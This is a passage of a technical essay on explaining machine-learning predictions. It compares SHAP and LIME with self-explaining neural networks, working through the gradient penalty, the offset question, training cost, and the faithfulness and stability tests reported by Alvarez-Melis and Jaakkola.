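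On this reading, the zero at the start of this section is the right answer. When x = 0, the model f(x) = x gives the average output, so there is no gap to divide. Completeness, which helped cause the trouble with change questions, is desirable here because shares that didn't add up to the gap would leave part of it unexplained. Merrick and Taly also show that SHAP values for a group of references break down into the values for each reference, so a user can check whether the comparisons behind an average differ widely.

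Kumar and colleagues dispute how SHAP divides up the difference between an output and the average output. They object that the average may not belong to any real person, so it can be odd to ask why the model gave this output rather than the average. They also show that when a model multiplies independent features that average zero, every feature gets an equal share. For the inputs 0.1 and 60, whose product is 6, each gets 3. Equal shares can be defended because neither input produces anything without the other, but they don't show a user which of the two values was unusual.

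Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, criticise SHAP's claim to be the unique fair method. They consider the uniqueness theorem meaningless because the many ways to turn a prediction into a game give such different results. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* rejects completeness as too restrictive and keeps only linearity. So the defence of SHAP as uniquely fair holds once the user has chosen a comparison and a way of removing features, and a provider should state both choices with the scores.

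Even then, the scores explain the model's output, not the event it predicts. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that better models and better explainers can't close this gap. Researchers test a model by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and they test an explanation by comparing it with the model. Neither test checks whether the model produces its predictions through the same process that produces the outcomes in nature. A high score for a gene in a disease model is a reason to run an experiment on that gene if other evidence makes its role in the disease plausible.

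### Inputs that could not exist

SHAP's second problem, which affects credit-sharing as well, is that its usual, marginal version fills in absent features with values that may not fit the remaining ones. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two. If the columns are a rectangle's width, height and area, SHAP may keep a width of 2 and a height of 3 but replace the area with 20. No such rectangle appeared in the training data, so the network's output for it may be arbitrary, but SHAP still uses that output to calculate the scores. LIME can also create mismatched inputs, because it adds independent noise to each column.

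Two models can give the same output for every possible rectangle and still get different explanations. Suppose both take width, height and area as inputs, but one outputs the area and the other multiplies width by height. For a rectangle with an area of 6, with zero as the reference for all three inputs, SHAP's contributions for width, height and area are (0, 0, 6) for the first model and (3, 3, 0) for the second.

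Whether that is a fault depends on the question. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the usual version. They argue that dropping a feature is an intervention on the model's input, so the replacement values should not depend on the remaining features. The two rectangle models compute their outputs differently, and these scores reflect that. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) accepts this argument for questions about interventions on the model. For questions about which features carry information in the real data, it counts the impossible inputs as a drawback.

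The main remedy is conditional SHAP, which avoids impossible combinations of feature values. It gives both rectangle models the same scores. But it can give a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores, as it did in the previous section with a height that only tracked the width. Kumar and colleagues point out that this can help an auditor find a stand-in for a protected characteristic, such as a neighbourhood that reveals race. But such a score is an error for an engineer who wants to know what the model computes.

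The conditional version is also hard to compute. In principle, it requires a separate distribution for each of the 2ᵈ subsets of a model's d features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that these distributions are typically unknown, so programs have to approximate them, and any errors in the approximation carry over to the explanation. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, two current software packages, shapr and xplainfi, don't supply confidence intervals proven to be reliable for the conditional importance scores they return.

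A redundant column can also change SHAP scores without changing the model's predictions. Suppose a model computes x₁x₂ from independent features that average zero. At (2, 3), the conditional version of SHAP gives each feature a score of 3. If a third column is added that is an exact copy of x₂, a formula that Kumar and colleagues derive gives x₁ a score of 4, and x₂ and its copy 1 each. The share of x₁ rises from half to two-thirds.

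*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) concludes that no single way of filling in features is right for every purpose. The version that is easiest to understand may not be the best in other respects. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a version that draws every absent feature independently, which produces even more impossible inputs than the usual version. None of these choices makes SHAP measure the slope. In the example f(x) = x, there are no other features to condition on, so every version that averages over the data returns zero at x = 0, where the slope is 1.

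### LIME outside its neighbourhood

With small random noise, LIME estimates the model's slope near an input. Its coefficients needn't add up to the output minus a baseline, so the impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods doesn't apply to it. For model B at x = 1, LIME returns a coefficient of −1, which correctly predicts that a small increase in x lowers the output.

LIME's line can be wrong about large changes. Extended from x = 1 to x = 0, it predicts an output of 2, but the true output is 0. SHAP's score of 1 correctly gives the size of this change in output, because SHAP's baseline is 0. With several features, though, a SHAP score can be wrong about the effect of setting one feature to its baseline. For the product at (2, 3), SHAP gives the width a score of 3, but setting the width to zero lowers the output by 6.

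Widening the neighbourhood doesn't solve the problem. Model B has a slope of about 1.22 below 0.9 and −1 above it, so a LIME fit that spans both pieces gives a single slope between the two that matches neither. Bilodeau and colleagues find that local methods in general are unreliable for questions about behaviour outside their neighbourhood.

A very small neighbourhood can also mislead. The function x + 0.001 · sin(10,000x) stays within 0.001 of the line y = x, but its slope swings between −9 and 11, so the gradient at one point reflects the sine term's ripple rather than the overall trend. LIME with noise of 0.1 would average out the ripple and return a coefficient close to 1, which better predicts the effect of any change large enough to matter.

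*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this result. It defines an explanation as informative if it narrows the models that could have produced the prediction to a smaller set that is less able to fit random labels. A gradient is not informative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, because the function could do almost anything a short distance from the input. SHAP values are also uninformative for decision trees of unrestricted depth. Gradients become informative when the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small, and SHAP values become informative when the trees are shallow. The provider can also make an explanation informative by reporting a region throughout which it stays nearly the same. A post hoc method can find such a region only if the network already has one, but a developer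 can train the network to have one.

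## How can a loss function make a network supply its own coefficients?

In a self-explaining neural network (SENN), the coefficients are a step in computing the prediction. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola start from a linear model and let its coefficients depend on the input:

f(x) = θ₁(x) · x₁ + θ₂(x) · x₂ + … + θₙ(x) · xₙ

A neural network turns the input into a list of coefficients, θ(x). The model then multiplies each coefficient by its feature and adds the results. For the rectangle with sides (2, 3), the network might output (1.5, 1), which gives the area, 1.5 · 2 + 1 · 3 = 6. This explanation doesn't require running the model on altered copies of the input, and the contributions, here 3 and 3, always add up to the output. But the coefficients aren't necessarily slopes. Here, the slopes of the area are 3 and 2, twice the coefficients. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a penalty to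 the loss for differences between the coefficients and the slopes.

### The parts of the model

The general form replaces the features with concepts, which are higher-level quantities computed from them:

f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x))

A concept encoder h computes the k concepts, a second network θ computes a coefficient for each, and an aggregator g combines the products of the concepts and their coefficients, usually by adding them. A concept can be the total of a group of features, the output of a filter that an expert designed, or the distance to a typical example. The network can also learn its concepts. If h(x) = x, the concepts are the original features. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used this choice for all their tabular data, with a small coefficient network that had layers of 10, 5 and 5 units. In all their experiments with learned concepts, they gave the coefficient network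 a more complex architecture than the encoder, because most of the model's flexibility has to come from the coefficients.

A model of this form counts as self-explaining if it meets five conditions:

- P1: The aggregator is a sum of separate functions, one for each product θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), and each function moves in only one direction as its product grows.
- P2: The output never falls when one of the products rises.
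- P3: Close to any input, the coefficients change by at most a constant times the change in the concepts.
- P4: People can interpret each concept.
- P5: The number of concepts, k, is small.

A plain sum and a weighted sum with positive weights both meet P1 and P2. As Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola state it, P2 would also allow an aggregator that ignores a concept listed in the explanation. *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks* (2021) rules this out by requiring the output to rise strictly with each product. The penalty is meant to enforce P3, while P4 and P5 depend on the application.

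The explanation of a prediction is the list of concepts with their coefficients. A classifier needs a separate list of coefficients for every class, and users normally see the list for the predicted class.

### Many coefficients fit the same prediction

Suppose a SENN with two features outputs 5 at x = (1, 2). The coefficients (1, 2) fit, since 1 · 1 + 2 · 2 = 5, but so do (5, 0) and (−1, 3). The coefficients (1, 2) imply that both features raise the output, (5, 0) that the second feature has no effect, and (−1, 3) that the first feature lowers the output.

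The ambiguity isn't limited to one input. Take the function f(x) = x₁² + x₂², which equals 5 at (1, 2), and give the network the coefficients

θ(x) = (x₁ + t·x₂, x₂ − t·x₁)

for any fixed number t. Multiplying by the features and adding gives x₁² + t·x₁x₂ + x₂² − t·x₁x₂, and the terms with t cancel. Every t therefore gives the same predictions for all inputs. At (1, 2), the values t = 0, 2 and −1 produce the three lists above. The prediction error is the same in all three cases, so training on prediction error alone has no reason to prefer any of them. More training data wouldn't help either.

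The architecture can also represent almost any function. For any f, setting θ(x) = f(x) · x / ‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of x, reproduces f at every input except zero. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that an unconstrained SENN is no more interpretable than any other deep network, and Marcinkevičs and Vogt agree. Such a SENN has the form of a linear model, but its coefficients may not have the same meaning.

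### Deriving the penalty

If the coefficients were constants and the aggregator a plain sum, then θ would be the list of slopes of f with respect to the concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want θ(x) to behave this way near each input. They can't easily enforce it directly, because the network computes f from x, not from the concepts alone. The chain rule supplies a condition that they can compute. If the output depends on the features only through the concepts, then

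slopes of f per feature = (slopes of f per concept) · (slopes of the concepts per feature)

Write ∇f(x) for the gradient and J_h(x) for the table of slopes of each concept with respect to each feature, called a Jacobian. Putting θ(x) in place of the slopes per concept gives the penalty:

L_θ = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖

For example, suppose a model has one feature x, one concept h(x) = x² and a constant coefficient of 3. Its output, 3x², has slope 6x. The coefficient times the concept's slope is 3 · 2x, which is also 6x, so the penalty is zero. The model is nonlinear in the feature but linear in the concept, as the definition requires. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, a blog post about an extension of SENN, describes the penalty as the gap between the derivative of the whole model and the derivative with the coefficients held fixed.

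The full loss has three terms and two weights:

total loss = L_y + λ · L_θ + ξ · L_h

L_y is the prediction error. L_h applies only when the network learns its own concepts and measures how badly a decoder reconstructs the input from them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set ξ to 0.00002 whenever they learned concepts and tried many values of λ up to 1.

With h(x) = x, each concept has slope 1 in its own feature and 0 in the others, so the penalty is simply ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖, the distance between the coefficients and the true slopes. For x₁² + x₂² at (1, 2), the slopes are (2, 4), and the penalty separates the three lists:

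| Coefficients | Weighted sum | Slopes minus coefficients | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5 | (1, 2) | 2.24 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | (−3, 4) | 5.00 |
| (−1, 3) | 5 | (3, 1) | 3.16 |

The penalty favours (1, 2), the most sensible of the three. But those coefficients are still only half the slopes.

### What a zero penalty means

The product rule shows what the penalty restricts when h(x) = x. Changing a feature xⱼ affects θ(x) · x in two ways: the feature itself changes, and so do all the coefficients:

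∂f/∂xⱼ = θⱼ(x) + x₁ · ∂θ₁/∂xⱼ + … + xₙ · ∂θₙ/∂xⱼ

Let J be the Jacobian of the coefficients, with ∂θᵢ/∂xⱼ in row i and column j. The equations for all the features then combine into ∇f = θ + Jᵀx, so the penalty equals ‖Jᵀx‖.

For the rectangle, the coefficients θ(x) = (x₂/2, x₁/2), each half the length of the other side, give the area at every input. At (2, 3), they equal (1.5, 1). Each coefficient changes by 0.5 per unit of the other feature, so Jᵀx = (0.5 · 3, 0.5 · 2) = (1.5, 1). This equals the slopes (3, 2) minus the coefficients, and its length is 1.80.

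If the penalty is zero everywhere, then θ = ∇f everywhere, and the model's formula becomes f(x) = x · ∇f(x). To see which functions satisfy this, multiply all features by a positive number t and look at the ratio f(tx)/t. Its derivative with respect to t is

[ tx · ∇f(tx) − f(tx) ] / t²

The bracket is zero by the same formula applied at tx, so the ratio doesn't change with t. The ratio equals f(x) at t = 1, so f(tx) = t · f(x). Such a function is homogeneous of degree 1, which means, for example, that doubling every feature doubles the output. Conversely, any differentiable function with this property has zero penalty if its coefficients are its slopes.

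The length of a rectangle's diagonal, f(x) = ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂²), is in this class, and its slopes are x/‖x‖. For sides (3, 4), the diagonal is 5 and the slopes are (0.6, 0.8). Using these slopes as coefficients gives 0.6 · 3 + 0.8 · 4 = 5, with zero penalty. The rectangle's area isn't in the class, because doubling both sides quadruples it.

But the diagonal's length is a curved function of the rectangle's sides, so its coefficients change with the input. At (4, 3) they are (0.8, 0.6), and for a very wide, flat rectangle they approach (1, 0). Using the coefficients from (3, 4) at (5, 0) predicts a diagonal of 3, when the true value is 5. The coefficients also change much faster for small rectangles. At (0.03, 0.04) they are again (0.6, 0.8), but a step of only 0.045, to (0.05, 0), changes them to (1, 0).

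The penalty does not detect this because it measures a change in the coefficients only by its effect on the weighted sum. As the width grows from 3, the first coefficient rises at a rate of 0.128 and the second falls at a rate of 0.096. Multiplied by the sides, the two changes cancel: 3 · 0.128 − 4 · 0.096 = 0.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes the penalty as a measure of how close the coefficients are to being constant, and *C-SENN* (2022), which proposes a later variant, states that the penalty makes them robust to small changes in the concepts. Constant coefficients do give a zero penalty, but on the diagonal the penalty is zero even though the coefficients change. A large penalty reliably indicates changing coefficients, since Jᵀx can't be large for a moderate x unless J is large too, but a small penalty doesn't show whether the coefficients are steady.

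A real network can't compute these coefficients exactly, because they jump at the origin. If the penalty is zero everywhere, the coefficients are constant along each ray from the origin. If they are also continuous at the origin, they must be the same on all rays, so the model is an ordinary linear one. But training only makes the penalty small, and only at the training inputs. The smooth coefficients θ(x) = x / √(‖x‖² + 0.01) have a penalty of 0.0004 at (3, 4) and turn almost exactly as fast as those of the true diagonal. Their penalty is sizeable only near the origin, where it reaches 0.38.

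The penalty can also be large for a linear function. For example, a SENN with one feature has to write f(x) = 5 + 2x as θ(x) · x, so the coefficient must be 2 + 5/x. At x = 1 the coefficient is 7, the slope is 2 and the penalty is 5. The function is a linear model with an intercept, which needs no explainer, yet the penalty pushes the network away from it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore overstate the penalty's effect when they say on their conference poster that it ensures that the model behaves locally like a linear one. The penalty makes the coefficients match the slopes at each input, but it doesn't stop those slopes from changing nearby.

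### Adding up to the output or predicting a change

In a SENN with h(x) = x, the products of the coefficients and the features must add up to the output, as SHAP's contributions do when the baseline is zero and the model's output there is also zero. The penalty also pushes the same coefficients to predict how the output changes when the features change slightly, as LIME's coefficients do when its random noise is small. For most functions, no set of coefficients can meet both requirements.

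At (2, 3), the coefficients (1.5, 1) give the correct area of 6, but if both sides grow by 0.1, they give an increase of 0.25, about half the true increase of 0.51. The slopes (3, 2) give a much closer increase of 0.5, but an area of 12.

The conflict sets a minimum for the penalty. Since θ · x = f(x), multiplying the difference ∇f − θ by x and adding gives x · ∇f − f, whatever the coefficients are. The length of the difference must therefore satisfy

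‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖ ≥ |x · ∇f(x) − f(x)| / ‖x‖

For the area at (2, 3), this minimum is |12 − 6| / √13 = 1.66, and the coefficients (2.08, 0.62) reach it. They are a little closer to the slopes than (1.5, 1), and their products with the inputs still add up to 6. The network can get below 1.66 only if it computes the area incorrectly around this input.

The network could instead compute √(6x₁x₂). This function's output at (2, 3) is also 6, and its slopes there are exactly (1.5, 1), so the coefficients (1.5, 1) correctly predict how it changes. Its penalty is zero everywhere, but for a rectangle twice as wide and twice as high, its output is 12 rather than 24. A larger λ pushes the network closer to such a function during training, while allowing more error in the area.

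With a single feature, the model's output determines its coefficient, because θ(x) has to equal f(x)/x. Models A and B from the previous section, whose slopes at x = 1 are 1 and −1, both output 1 there, so both get a coefficient of 1. But the penalty is 0 for A and 2 for B, so penalised training favours models like A. A SENN can therefore avoid the ambiguity that makes SHAP scores unreliable for questions about change, because the penalty narrows the range of functions that the network is likely to learn.

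A provider can also compute the penalty for a new input and report it with the explanation. When h(x) = x, the penalty is the exact distance between the coefficients and the slopes, so no single coefficient can differ from its slope by more than the penalty. With a penalty of 0.01, the coefficients would be trustworthy for very small changes to the input. Whether they can be trusted for larger changes depends on how fast the slopes change.

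### Adding an offset

The linear model that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola start from has a fixed offset, θ₀, to which the weighted features are added. They acknowledge leaving it out when they let the coefficients vary, but the omission matters a good deal because the weighted sum is then always 0 when all features are 0. They standardise the features of their benchmark tables from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets, so an input of all zeros is the average case. A two-class model that uses the usual logistic function to turn the sum into a probability would give this case exactly 50% for each class, however rare one of them is.

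Suppose the network may also compute an offset that depends on the input:

f(x) = θ(x) · x + b(x)

At (2, 3), the coefficients can now be (3, 2), because an offset of −6 brings the sum of 12 back to 6. An offset of −x₁x₂ does the same for any other rectangle. More generally, the offset b(x) = f(x) − x · ∇f(x) lets the coefficients equal the slopes of any differentiable function f. This removes the conflict between the two jobs, but it also removes the restriction on f. Even the jagged function from the previous section, x + 0.001 · sin(10,000x), can have zero penalty, although its coefficients swing widely over tiny changes in x.

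In this version, the penalty only trains one part of the network to copy the gradient of the whole. Standard software can compute that gradient for an ordinary network without special training. The coefficients also no longer account for the output by themselves, because the width and the height are credited with 6 each and the −6 belongs to neither.

*Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) uses a constant offset as a compromise in a SENN that allocates a mobile network's resources. It keeps h(x) = x and adds a trainable constant b for each action. This constant is meant to absorb the preference for an action that is the same in every situation, so that the coefficients represent what is particular to the current one. A constant works for 5 + 2x, where b = 5 allows a coefficient of exactly 2, but not for the area, where an offset of −6 is right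 only for rectangles with an area of 6. At (1, 1), the slopes would need an offset of −1.

Many ordinary networks would also need an offset that changes with the input. A network built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, computes a function made of flat pieces. *Explainable Bayesian deep learning through input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) derives the exact coefficients and offset for the piece that contains a given input. Both generally differ from piece to piece, so a single constant offset can't be correct for the whole model.

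Whether a SENN has an offset can be hard to tell from its code. Kazhdan (2022), in *concept based xai*, published a TensorFlow version of SENN in which the aggregator multiplies coefficients by concepts and adds nothing else. But the user supplies the concept encoder, which can include a concept that always equals 1, and that concept's coefficient is then a free offset. Because the concept is constant, its slope with respect to every feature is zero, so its coefficient drops out of θᵀJ_h and the penalty compares only the other coefficients with the gradient. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, the repository that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola published, the aggregators and concept encoders are also in separate files, and the README doesn't mention an offset. Readers have to check both files to find out whether an experiment trained a SENN with an offset.

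Another problem in Kazhdan's library is that one aggregator converts the sums into probabilities, but the training code then compares the slopes of the probabilities with the coefficients of the sums. If one of two classes has constant coefficients, the other has coefficients of zero, and both are equally likely, the slopes of the first class's probability are a quarter of its coefficients. The training code therefore penalizes a linear classifier, even though its coefficients never change.

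### The stability condition

P3 was supposed to ensure stable coefficients. In full, it requires that for every input x₀ there are a distance δ > 0 and a number L such that

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L · ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

for all x within δ of x₀. Both numbers may be different for every input, and L may be as large as necessary. With h(x) = x, any smooth θ therefore meets the condition, because a smooth function has a finite rate of change at each input and L can be set slightly above it. The coefficient θ(x) = sin(10,000x) qualifies with L = 10,000, although it goes from its highest value to its lowest within 0.0003 of a unit. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola chose a local condition because a single limit for all inputs might be too strict for irregular data, but a condition without any limit on L excludes no smooth network.

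The condition can fail when the concepts are not the features themselves. Suppose h(x) = x² and θ(x) = x. Between 0 and a nearby x, the coefficient changes by |x| but the concept changes by only x², so no constant L satisfies the condition there.

A reviewer of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's paper objected that the stability bound covers only a very small region around the input, when people want to compare an input with the rest of the data. The objection is right about the definition, which doesn't say how small δ may be. The reviewer also complained that a network that computes the coefficients "just moves the uninterpretability" from the prediction to the coefficients. That is also fair, since a refused applicant may learn that the coefficient for income was 3 but not why. LIME's coefficients have the same limitation, though, and a steady coefficient can be useful to someone who doesn't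 know where it came from.

Stability therefore has to come from a small L. The gradient penalty may well reduce L, because the simplest way to make ‖Jᵀx‖ small is to make all of J small. In Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's tests, described in the next section, coefficients were steadier with larger λ, but the formula doesn't guarantee this, as the diagonal shows.

Later models restrict the coefficients more directly. *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks*, which looks for influences between time series, adds one penalty that smooths the coefficients and another that drives many of them towards zero. Together, the two penalties considerably improved the results on simulated brain-scan data. *Self-explaining Hierarchical Model for Intraoperative Time Series* (2022), which uses data recorded during surgery, trains the coefficients to match the gradient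 and derives an upper bound on how fast the coefficients change.

Together, those two requirements do produce local linearity. If the coefficients equal the slopes, then J contains the second derivatives of f, which measure its curvature. If J never stretches a step by more than a factor of L in the neighbourhood, a linear prediction for a step of length r is wrong by at most L · r² / 2. For the area with coefficients (3, 2) and an offset, L is 1. A step of 0.1 in each side has r² = 0.02, so the bound is 0.01, which equals the gap between the predicted area of 6.5 and the true area of 6.51.

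### The cost of differentiating a gradient

Ordinary training computes how the loss changes with each of the network's internal weights and adjusts the weights accordingly. A SENN's loss already contains a gradient, that of the output with respect to the features. Training therefore has to differentiate this gradient with respect to the weights as well.

The software first runs the network forwards to get the coefficients and the prediction. It then works backwards from the prediction to the features to get the slopes, recording each operation as it goes. It computes the penalty from the slopes and the coefficients and adds it to the prediction error. Finally, it works backwards through everything it has recorded, including the first backward pass, so it has to keep the intermediate results of both earlier passes in memory until the end.

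In a network dominated by matrix multiplications, training a SENN with one output and h(x) = x takes roughly twice the computation of ordinary training. If a forward pass takes 1 unit, an ordinary training step takes 1 + 2 = 3 units, because differentiating a matrix multiplication requires two more of the same size. For the SENN, the forward pass and the pass back to the features take 1 unit each, and differentiating both takes another 4, for a total of 6 units.

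The penalty takes much more computation when the network has several outputs, because each class has its own slopes. With ten classes, the software needs one forward pass and ten passes back to the features, and differentiating all eleven brings the total to 33 units, eleven times the ordinary amount. Learned concepts add the slopes of every concept with respect to every feature, which is why a comment in Kazhdan's code describes this penalty as the trickiest and most computationally demanding part of the loss. Developers can reduce the total to 6 units by penalising only one randomly chosen class for each training example, but this makes the penalty noisier. After training, the network makes predictions without the penalty, and a single forward pass produces both the output and its coefficients.

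## Are built-in explanations more faithful and stable than LIME and SHAP in tests?

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared SENN with LIME, KernelSHAP and five other post hoc methods on datasets that were small even then. They used MNIST's handwritten digits, several tables from the UCI repository, and the COMPAS data, which combine defendants' demographic details and prior offences with a private company's scores for their risk of reoffending. They also trained a SENN on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but showed only examples of its explanations.

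### Accuracy

On MNIST, SENN classified 99.11% of the test digits correctly without the penalty and 98.7% with the largest penalty weight, λ = 1. On COMPAS it reached 82.02% accuracy, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression, a linear classifier. On CIFAR-10 it reached 78.56%, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider on par for a network of that size trained with some form of regularisation.

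Logistic regression is a weak baseline because, on its own, it misses interactions between features. *Towards Faithful Neural Network Intrinsic Interpretation with Shapley Additive Self-Attribution* (2023) also compares SENN with an ordinary network. It measures AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In detecting Higgs bosons, SENN had an AUC of 0.756 and the ordinary network 0.877. For credit card fraud, SENN had 0.892, while the ordinary network and logistic regression both had 0.962. On census incomes, the gap between SENN and the ordinary network was only 0.01.

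These figures come from a paper that promotes SASANet, a rival built-in design, although the paper reports tuning every model carefully. SASANet reached 0.872 on the Higgs data, so most of SENN's loss there probably comes from its particular design, not from having a built-in explanation.

### Removing a feature

To test faithfulness, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed each feature in turn, recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell, and correlated these drops with the scores the explanation gave the features. They report that SENN did better than LIME and SHAP on the UCI tabular datasets.

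In most models, removing a feature means replacing its value, for example by painting a pixel black. "Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks" tests SENNs by setting the feature's coefficient to zero and leaving the input alone. The paper describes this as more reliable because it needs no artificial input. But the coefficient network still receives the "removed" feature and uses it to compute all the other coefficients.

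The previous section's three SENNs for x₁² + x₂² show how much this matters at (1, 2):

| Coefficients | Contributions | Drops after zeroing each coefficient | Drops after setting each feature to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |
| (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (1, 4) |
| (−1, 3) | (−1, 6) | (−1, 6) | (1, 4) |

Zeroing a coefficient lowers the sum by exactly that feature's contribution, so every SENN's contributions pass this test perfectly, even if they rank the features in the wrong order. The drops correlate less closely with the coefficients alone, but they still come from the explanation being tested. SENN's advantage in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that its scores are more faithful.

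Changing the input can produce copies unlike the training data, a problem SHAP also has. Madsen and colleagues address this by including two requirements in their definition of faithfulness. Agreement requires the scores to predict the effects of a stated family of changes to within some tolerance. Validity requires the model's training to have covered inputs changed in that way. Most removal tests of ordinary networks don't meet the validity requirement.

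The way a test removes words can affect the results more than the choice of explainer. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tests several explainers on a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. On one task, removing the words that KernelSHAP ranked highest lowered the model's probability by 0.658. A variant called S1-SHAP did slightly better, with 0.664. Replacing the words with a mask symbol instead reduced the drops to 0.584 and 0.598. Both results changed by about 0.07, roughly ten times the original gap between the explainers. LIME and both versions of SHAP still beat random scores with either method, so the test can separate good explanations from useless ones, but it can't determine which of two explainers is better when their scores are close.

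### Searching for the worst neighbour

For stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola look for the nearby input at which the explanation changes most relative to the size of the step:

L̂(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

Here e(x) is the list of scores, which for SENN is the coefficients θ(x). For LIME and SHAP, the features replace the concepts h. A lower L̂ means a more stable explanation. The gradient of the rectangle's area is (x₂, x₁), so any change in the sides changes the gradient by the same distance, and L̂ is exactly 1.

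SENN had much lower values than every other method on the datasets compared. Increasing the penalty weight λ made its coefficients steadier but reduced accuracy somewhat, though a small penalty often improved accuracy. In one COMPAS example, two people differed only in whether the data recorded them as African American. A SENN trained with the penalty gave them more consistent explanations than one trained without it.

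The experimenters could follow gradients to find the worst neighbour for SENN, but they had to search by trial for the other methods, with 200 calls to most explainers and only 40 to LIME because it was slow. A weaker search can miss the worst case but can't exaggerate it, so this difference favoured LIME.

The sample size had the opposite effect. LIME and SHAP used 100 samples per explanation, although LIME's default for tables is 5,000. For the rectangle's area, LIME with noise of 0.1 and 100 samples has a standard error of 0.017 per coefficient, so two independent runs typically differ by about 0.035 even at the same input. If the inputs are 0.01 apart, this difference alone gives a ratio of about 3.5, when the true value is 1. With 5,000 samples, it would give about 0.5. A search for the largest ratio also tends to select the runs with the largest random error.

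A third difference, between coefficients and contributions, would remain even with unlimited samples. For the linear model f(x) = 3x, the coefficient is always 3, so its L̂ is zero. The SHAP value is 3 times the difference between x and its average, so its L̂ is 3. The SHAP value correctly changes with x, but the change counts as instability in this test.

LIME and SHAP do have a stability problem, though. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, added slight noise to MNIST digits and found that LIME's explanations changed dramatically while the classifier's probabilities barely changed. LIME and SHAP explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably for a two-layer network. The experiment on UCI datasets used random forests, whose outputs jump whenever a feature crosses a split, so some of the measured instability may have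 come from the forests.

Post hoc methods also differ in how robust they are. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) scored the robustness of several methods on a network trained on the Adult census data, with higher scores being better. LIME scored 17.8 and SHAP 13.5, while DeepLIFT, a post hoc method that compares the activity of a network's internal units with their activity on a reference input, scored 85.0. The ranking of LIME and SHAP also varies between studies. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* reports an average sensitivity of 1.362 for KernelSHAP and 0.181 for LIME in one group of predictions, but LIME's faithfulness varied the most of the three methods in that study.

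A better version of the 2018 test would run LIME and SHAP on the trained SENN, because smoother models tend to have more stable explanations. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves that if a model with d features never changes its output by more than L per unit of distance, exact SHAP values change by at most 2√d · L per unit, or about 11L for thirty features. Agarwal and colleagues prove a similar limit for LIME with Gaussian noise. It rises with the model's steepest slope and falls as the noise gets wider. Some of SENN's lead may therefore come from a smoother model, which would also have helped LIME and SHAP.

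### Stable coefficients, unstable concepts

L̂ can miss instability when a SENN learns its own concepts. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, showed that small changes to an MNIST digit could greatly change the concepts while the predicted digit stayed the same. In their example, an altered 9 still looked like a 9 and SENN still classified it as one, but its concept values were close to those of a 2. The coefficients hardly changed. Across the test set, an altered digit's concept values were often closer to those of an example of a different digit than an unaltered digit's were to those of the nearest example of its own digit.

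A user who reads the concepts would get a misleading explanation despite an excellent L̂. L̂ divides the change in the coefficients by the change in the concepts, so a large jump in the concepts lowers it. Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness in PrototypeDL, a network that compares an input with learned typical examples. Its coefficients are constant, so L̂ is zero for every input, however much the concepts change.

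The ratio also depends on the concepts' units. Multiplying every concept by 10 and dividing every coefficient by 10 leaves the predictions and contributions the same but divides L̂ by 100. A fair measure would compare the whole explanation, concepts and coefficients together, with the change in the original input. When h(x) = x, as in SENN's tabular experiments, the concepts can't jump and this problem disappears.

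### When should an explanation change?

A steady explanation is wrong where the model changes sharply. For model B, from the section on input changes, the correct coefficients at 0.89 and 0.91 are 1.22 and −1, so the ratio is 111. LIME with noise of 0.1 and unlimited copies returns 0.20 and 0.02. This lowers the ratio to about 9, but neither value matches the correct coefficient.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* warns that averaging explanations over a region can drastically reduce their faithfulness. A survey passage in *φ-Table* (2025) says that training a model to be robust can reduce the sensitivity of its explanations without keeping them faithful. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), training objectives that made image classifiers rely less on misleading shortcuts did not necessarily make LIME, SHAP or four other post hoc methods more faithful.

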